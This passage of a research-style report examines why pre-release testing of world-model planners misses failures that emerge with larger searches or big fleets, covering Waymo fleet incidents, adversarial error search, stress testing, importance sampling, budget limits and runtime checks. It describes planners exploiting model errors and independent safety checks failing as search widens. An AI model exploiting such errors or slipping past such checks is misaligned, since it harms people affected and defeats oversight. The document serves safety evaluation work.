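Simulations of real cities show a weaker form of this effect. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, modelled Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers following a navigation service. Traffic converged on fewer roads as the share grew, and the variety of routes fell by up to 14 percent when every driver followed the advice. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but beyond some threshold the savings shrank or disappeared, or emissions rose. A trial with a few users could therefore find a benefit that disappears when everyone uses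 the service.

Letting the cars learn from experience does not reliably fix this. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), simulated cars learned their routes at the same time, and standard learning methods often failed to find the best solution even in trivial cases. Human drivers also adapt to the automated cars, and nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. Central control helped in some cases, but it requires passengers to reveal their destinations.

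Waymo has had a small, harmless case of copies triggering each other. It added a feature that made its cars honk when another car reversed too close to them. The company told CBS News that the feature worked well in the city but went off unexpectedly often "in our own parking lots". A video showed more than two dozen cars in one lot, some of them honking at each other at 4 a.m. Waymo changed the software. The reversing car in the lot was another copy, whereas on the street it usually belongs to someone else. A lot with 25 cars has 300 pairs that could get too close, while a test with one car has none.

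Copies can also compete for the same help. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before driving on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Gioino puts the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars and reports that cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

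A procedure can work for a small fleet and fail for a large one. Suppose 20 employees each answer one request a minute, and during an outage each moving car asks for help every 20 minutes. A fleet of 100 cars sends at most five requests a minute, so replies come promptly. A fleet of 1,000 would send 50 a minute if all the cars were moving, but the employees can answer only 20. Cars therefore queue until about 600 are waiting and 400 are moving, and each request takes half an hour to answer. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could decide more on their own. In this example, the queue would stay short if each car asked less than once every 50 minutes.

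## Can testing before release be made to cover the search that follows?

Developers can try to close the gap between the test and the released planner in several ways. They can use more computing in the test than the planner will use later, or search directly for the model's errors. They can retrain the model on the errors they find, or keep the released planner within the limits they tested. They can also try to prove that every plan is safe, or keep checking plans after release. None of these methods covers every way a planner's search can widen.

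### Spending more on the test than the planner will spend later

For a single decision, searching more plans than the released planner does can take little computing time. On Cube, Li and colleagues measured one planner's time at 34.3 seconds per episode when each search scored 9,000 plans, and 10.9 seconds when it scored 600. If time grows linearly with the number of plans, an episode with 900,000 plans per search, 100 times as many as the released planner scores, takes about 42 minutes. Developers could run 148 such episodes on one graphics processor in a little over four days.

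A planner that shows no errors at the larger budget may still make them at the smaller one, because its success rate can both rise and fall as the budget grows. Developers therefore also have to test the released budget and several in between. Similarly, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that passing the most critical version of a test generally does not guarantee that an automated driving system will pass the milder ones, though engineers often assume it does.

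Suppose a fleet has 4,000 robots, and each runs 100 of the Cube episodes a day at the ordinary budget. Together they use about 3,800 processor-hours a day, or 159 processors running continuously. A test with as many episodes as the fleet will run in a year would need those 159 processors for a year. By the rule of three, the test would need three times as many episodes, with no failures, to bring the upper limit on the year's expected failures below one.

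A company with 4,000 robots might pay for that, because this world model is small and a simulator carries out the plans. Testing on real roads would take much longer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker that considers one accident worse than the loss of 100 million miles of faultless driving. It would have to show a failure rate below one in 100 million miles, which takes about 300 million miles without a failure. This would take almost three years at the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in late 2025. To outspend deployment on a language model with millions of users, a developer would have to buy more computing than all of those users together.

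Developers could instead stop testing when more computing no longer adds anything. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve are still getting harder as the budget grows. About 8 percent of its short hacking tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. AISI is also working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

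Even a curve that has levelled off covers only a limited set of tasks. If a tenfold increase in the budget solves none of 78 previously unsolved tasks, up to 4 percent of similar tasks could still become solvable. The right budget also changes with each model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, and its estimate of how fast hacking ability is improving was about 60 percent higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Users' budgets also grow as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell tenfold every year, a test at 100 times today's usual budget would cover what today's usual spending could buy for only two years.

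### Searching for the model's errors directly

A larger search budget is unlikely to expose an error if the plans that reach it score poorly on the tested goals, as plans into the faulty corner do when the robot's goal is the dock. A tester can instead score each plan by the distance between its predicted end point and its true end point in the simulator. The plan into the corner then scores three metres whatever the goal, and a search that ruled out large errors would do so for every goal.

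In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for errors this way. Their method fits a statistical model to the errors it has measured so far, then tries starting conditions where the predicted error is large or the prediction is very uncertain. It also takes the worst conditions found so far and changes one property at a time, such as where the agent starts.

They tested it on LeWM with 12,016 valid starting conditions for Push-T. A search succeeded if it found a prediction error above a fixed threshold within 64 tries. Random search succeeded in 10.9 percent of runs, a standard optimiser in 40.6 percent and the new method in 54.7 percent, though the last two figures did not differ significantly. The rate for random search implies that only about 22 of the 12,016 conditions produce errors above the threshold, so random search would need about 440 tries to match the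 new method's success rate with 64.

The worst errors also came in clusters. On a smaller grid, conditions next to the worst ones had an average error of 1.25, compared with 0.61 for those next to middling ones. Clustered errors are easier to find than isolated ones. In tests on Atari games, however, random search or the standard optimiser did best. Shi and colleagues also stress that the search does not estimate how common an error will be in use.

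The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which one action reaches the goal slightly more often than another, and an arbitrarily small prediction error reverses the model's ranking of them. In another, the model's predictions of what happens next are as wrong as possible, but the errors don't affect reward, so it still values every action correctly. The reversal in the first example matters little if success is the only concern, but the slightly worse action could also be the dangerous one. A tester can allow for this by searching the plans the model rates as safe for those that do the most harm in the simulator.

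Nearly every learned model has errors, so a search for them usually finds some. The developers then have to work out which ones a planner could exploit.

### What a tester can do that the released planner can't

A tester can choose where the system starts. From the robot's usual position, the faulty corner is 15 steps away. If only one sequence of moves leads there, a random plan finds it with probability 10⁻¹⁵. If the tester places the robot next to the corner, one random move in ten exposes the error. The starting state has to be one the robot could reach, or the failure may be a false alarm.

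The tester also has no deadline and can search for weeks, while the released planner has seconds. More importantly, the simulator shows the true outcome of every plan, so the tester can direct the search towards actual failures. The released planner has only the model's predictions to guide its search.

Developers also have records of earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues used data from early in an agent's training, when it failed often, to train a predictor of failure. For each test, they drew many starting conditions and ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. One agent had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than the agent's whole training to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one fall. Their method typically found one after 33 episodes,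 about 3,100 times faster than random testing. On a driving task, it was 198 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Errors that only a stronger search can find may not appear in the data from weaker versions.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for failures can return events so unlikely that they don't matter. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely route to a failure. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), one of its best-known uses was on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft, where it searched for the most likely flight paths that ended in a collision.

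Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial planner for automated trucks. Another vehicle and the truck end up in the same lane, and a learning program adds an error to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is. Write p(a_t) for the probability density of the error a_t at step t. The program earns

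Σ log p(a_t) − penalty

with no penalty if the truck crashes. If it doesn't crash, the penalty is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the closest distance between the two vehicles. Near misses therefore lose less than wide ones, which gives the search a direction to follow.

Suppose either of two error sequences would cause a crash. One has a single error of four standard deviations, and the other has four errors of one standard deviation each. If the errors are normally distributed, the log densities of these sequences are 8 and 2 lower, respectively, than that of an error-free sequence. The second sequence is therefore about 400 (e⁶) times as likely as the first, so the program ranks it higher.

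In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per crash. But the crashes were much alike, and the errors that caused them were very unlikely. Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images, to produce dangerous error sequences. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, at about 52 cents each, but they were more varied and far more likely. In five of the nine, the planner was at fault because the truck could still have braked in time.

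This study varied the sensor readings and did not look for errors in a world model. Developers could use the same method on a model by redefining failure as a plan that the model predicts will succeed but that fails in the simulator. Even then, the 94.6 percent would not be a failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures.

### Turning a biased search into a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for a deliberately biased choice of tests. The tester draws starting conditions from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, instead of from the distribution p expected in use. Each failure has weight p/q, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

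Suppose one in 10,000 of the robot's starts in use is near the faulty corner, and the tester starts 500 of 1,000 tests there. Each failure in those 500 tests has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. If 50 of them fail, the weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by all 1,000 tests gives an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000. It would take about 100,000 random tests to find one such failure.

The estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong if the tester has overlooked a dangerous region. The other 500 tests found no failures, but they rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 percent in the remaining regions, and that limit is 600 times the estimate. The method reduces the number of tests needed only where the tester already suspects trouble.

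Estimating a failure rate is harder than finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure but an estimate has to represent every kind. To estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability, Uesato and colleagues needed 14 times fewer episodes than random testing on the driving task and 34 times fewer on the humanoid task. These reductions are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions for finding a failure. They could check their estimates against millions of ordinary episodes, which is more than developers can usually run.

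In 2023, a University of Michigan team reported much larger gains for automated cars. According to the university's Mcity, the team removed the long stretches where everyone behaves as expected from driving data, then trained simulated traffic on the rest. The car under test then met dangerous situations far more often, which made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster while keeping the estimate unbiased. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combined importance sampling with a search for new failure regions to certify the probability of failure over a whole set of starting states.

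All of these methods depend on the simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that failures found in a simulator often do not occur in the real system. Its method uses a limited number of real tests to learn which simulated failures also occur there, and finds up to twice as many real failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

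### Retraining on the errors a test finds

Once a test has found errors, developers can retrain the model on them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tried this with DINO-WM and a planner that improves its actions by gradient steps. A simulator carried out the planner's plans, and the researchers added the true outcomes to the training data.

They compared this with a method that needs no simulator. It slightly changes the recorded states and actions in the way that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway. This makes the model less sensitive to such changes, so the planner has fewer plans to settle on that the model wrongly rates as low-cost. The table shows success rates with replanning, on 50 problems per task.

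| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's own plans | Retrained on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped on only one task, and it did not shrink the gap between predicted and true cost. The researchers conclude that missing data was not necessarily the cause of the failures. Ross and Bagnell's helicopter improved greatly when they retrained its model on data from its own flights. Retraining also worked for Tian and colleagues on Wall after they corrected the mislabelled positions. Retraining can therefore work well when it addresses the cause of the errors, but on Wall an adversarial rate of 3 to 5 percent remained, depending on how the team corrected the labels.

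Repeating the testing and repair might not remove the remaining errors either. Suppose a model has 100 errors and each repair creates r new ones on average. The developers then need 100/(1−r) repairs in total, which is 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, they never finish. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* does not measure anything like r, because it doesn't follow the model through repeated rounds of testing and repair. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee doesn't show that repetition would remove the remaining errors, because a policy that is good on average can still make rare, serious mistakes.

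### Testing until the planner passes

Repeated rounds of retraining and testing also weaken the evidence from the final test. A planner that fails on 1 percent of problems has a 23 percent chance of passing a test of 148 problems. If retraining doesn't change the failure rate and the developers test five versions, the chance that at least one passes is 72 percent. If they release the first version that passes, it may have passed by luck.

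They can correct for this by deciding in advance how many rounds to allow and making each test stricter. A planner that fails on 1 percent of problems has a 5 percent chance of getting through about 300 problems without a failure. With about 460 problems the chance falls to 1 percent, so the chance that such a planner passes at least one of five rounds is at most 5 percent.

Each round also needs new problems. Uesato and colleagues reran finished agents from starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures faster than random testing. However, one humanoid agent passed every old case and still fell from other starting positions, because training had fixed the known cases but not the underlying weakness.

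### Holding the released planner to what was tested

Developers can restrict the planner instead of extending the test. If they tested searches of 9,000 plans and 25 steps, they can set those numbers as limits in the released software. A pessimistic selection rule is less restrictive, since it lets the search grow but limits how often the planner picks a rare plan.

Li and colleagues' method for certifying smaller search budgets shows how developers might choose the limit. It runs a small search and the full search on the same episodes, then counts how often only the full search succeeds and how often only the small one does. It tries budgets from smallest to largest and accepts the first with at least a 95 percent probability, given the results, of lowering the success rate by no more than two percentage points.

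In one case on Cube, searching 300 plans succeeded in 83 of 100 episodes, compared with 85 for the full 9,000. The method still rejected the smaller budget, because it failed in 12 episodes where the full search succeeded and succeeded in 10 where the full search failed, which left the probability at about 50 percent. The method accepted 600 plans, which lost six of the full search's successes but succeeded in 13 episodes where it failed. Across 16 combinations of model and task, the accepted budgets averaged 30 percent of the full one. On new episodes, 14 of the 16 had success rates within two points of the full search, and the worst was six points lower.

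The method checks its results up to six times and stops at the first pass, so it can also accept a budget by chance. On Push-T, it accepted one budget after 20 episodes, when the calculated probability was 95.6 percent. The same calculation with all 100 episodes gave 51 percent. Li and colleagues say their certificate is not a guarantee across all budgets and stopping points.

It also certifies only task success, not safety. The 600-plan budget on Cube passed because it rescued more episodes than it broke, and it would still have passed if one of the six broken episodes had injured someone. To certify safety, developers would have to count harmful failures separately, without offsetting them against rescues. A hundred episodes without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 3 percent at that budget.

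A limit on the search closes one gap between testing and use, but it also rules out tasks that need a longer search. An agent restricted to 10 million tokens could not solve the hacking tasks that need 50 million, and the same would apply to useful work of that size. A limit on the length of each plan does not limit how long the robot works, and users can get around a limit on each task by splitting a long task into parts. Developers can enforce limits on their own servers, but not on a model that others have downloaded.

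### Proofs that cover every plan

On a small enough floor, developers can cover every plan by testing single moves. A floor of 100 by 100 squares with ten possible moves has 100,000 combinations of position and move. If the model predicts each of them correctly, and the next position depends only on the current position and the move, then it predicts every plan correctly, because a plan is a chain of such steps. These 100,000 checks cover all 10²⁵ plans of 25 steps, for every goal and search budget.

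A real floor is continuous, so the developers also need an assumption about the points they don't check. Suppose the squares are 10 centimetres wide and the developers check the centre of each, so no point is more than about 7 centimetres from a centre. Suppose also that moving the robot's starting point by one centimetre moves the end of its step by at most two centimetres, both in the model and in reality. Between a centre and any other point in its square, the predicted and real end points can then each move by at most about 14 centimetres, so the model's error can grow by at most about 28 centimetres. Squares a tenth as wide would reduce this margin to about 3 centimetres but require 100 times as many checks.

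The assumption fails at the wall, where a robot that starts one centimetre to the left of the door's edge hits the frame and one that starts a centimetre to the right drives through. The proof would have to treat such edges separately, and mistakes matter most there. The number of checks also becomes unmanageable for a system with as many variables as Ross and Bagnell's helicopter.

Developers could try to prove less, for example only that the chosen plan is better than a particular safe alternative. *Dual-Frontier* shows that such a certificate does not extend to other comparisons, even for the same task and model. A planner that compares 9,000 plans would need a certificate covering its choice among all of them.

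Both approaches still rely on the simulator or the written rules matching the real floor, and that match ends once someone closes the door.

### Checks after release

Developers can also catch bad plans while the planner is in use. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) divides a system built around a world model into six stages: data, state, dynamics, evaluation, action and feedback. A local error can pass through several stages before it causes harm, so developers can stop it at more than one point.

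Plans can also be checked just before the system acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) describes a method that tries actions from the highest estimated value downwards and carries out the first one that meets a safety condition. For a planner, the check needs information that the world model doesn't already use, such as a distance sensor, because a check based on the same model would let the robot drive into the faulty corner. Even an independent check becomes less reliable as the planner tries more plans. If the check wrongly passes 1 percent of bad plans, and 100 bad plans rank above the first good one, at least one of them gets through 63 percent of the time. A penalty inside the search, such as the round-trip check, has the same weakness.

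Errors can also be caught while the plan is being carried out. The planner in *OPINE-World* (2026) compares each prediction with what happens. If they don't match, the plan stops and the system gathers related examples to repair the model. The two-room robot would stop after its first step into the wall, when the model predicted 20 centimetres of movement and the robot hardly moved. This would keep the robot from pushing on but wouldn't prevent the first contact, so the method suits failures that build up gradually or start with a harmless mistake.

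Stopping also has drawbacks. Suppose 4,000 robots each make 100 plans of 25 steps a day, and the check raises a false alarm once in 10,000 steps. The fleet would then make 1,000 unnecessary stops a day. The developers need a way to stop the robots safely, as the stranded cars in Wuhan showed, and enough people to deal with the alarms.

A gradual release turns early use into a larger test. If 40 robots make 100 decisions a day for 75 days without a failure, the failure rate is at most about one in 100,000 decisions. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 could still have about four failures a day. Relying on the trial also means assuming that a first failure among the 40 robots would be tolerable and nothing important changes when the fleet grows.

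### How the answers compare

The table compares each answer with the five ways a planner's reach can widen after release. Proofs and later checks have separate rows because they cover different gaps.

| | More computing per decision | Longer plans and tasks | Learning after release | New goals, users and surroundings | Many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outspend deployment | Covers budgets up to the largest tested | Only with test tasks as long as real ones | Only for versions that existed in the test | Only for those in the test | Rarely affordable outside a simulator |
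| Search for model errors | Can find errors before a larger search does | Can start next to distant errors | Needs repeating after updates | Finds errors whatever the goal, but only in simulated surroundings | Finds shared flaws, but not effects between copies |
| Retrain and test again | Removes some errors and may add others | Helps if the new data include long plans | Needs repeating after updates | Helps only with conditions in the new data | One repair reaches every copy |
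| Limit the released planner | Closes the gap | Closes it for each plan, but not for a long run of plans | Only if learning is off | No effect | Limits each copy, but not the total |
| Prove all plans safe | Covers any budget | Covers any length if the proof holds for every step | Needs a new proof for each model | Covers all goals, but only modelled surroundings | Only if the model includes the other copies |
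| Check after release | Can stop bad plans at any budget | Works if errors show in time to recover | Can detect new errors and trigger a new test | Can detect unfamiliar conditions | Can share warnings, but many copies may stop at once |
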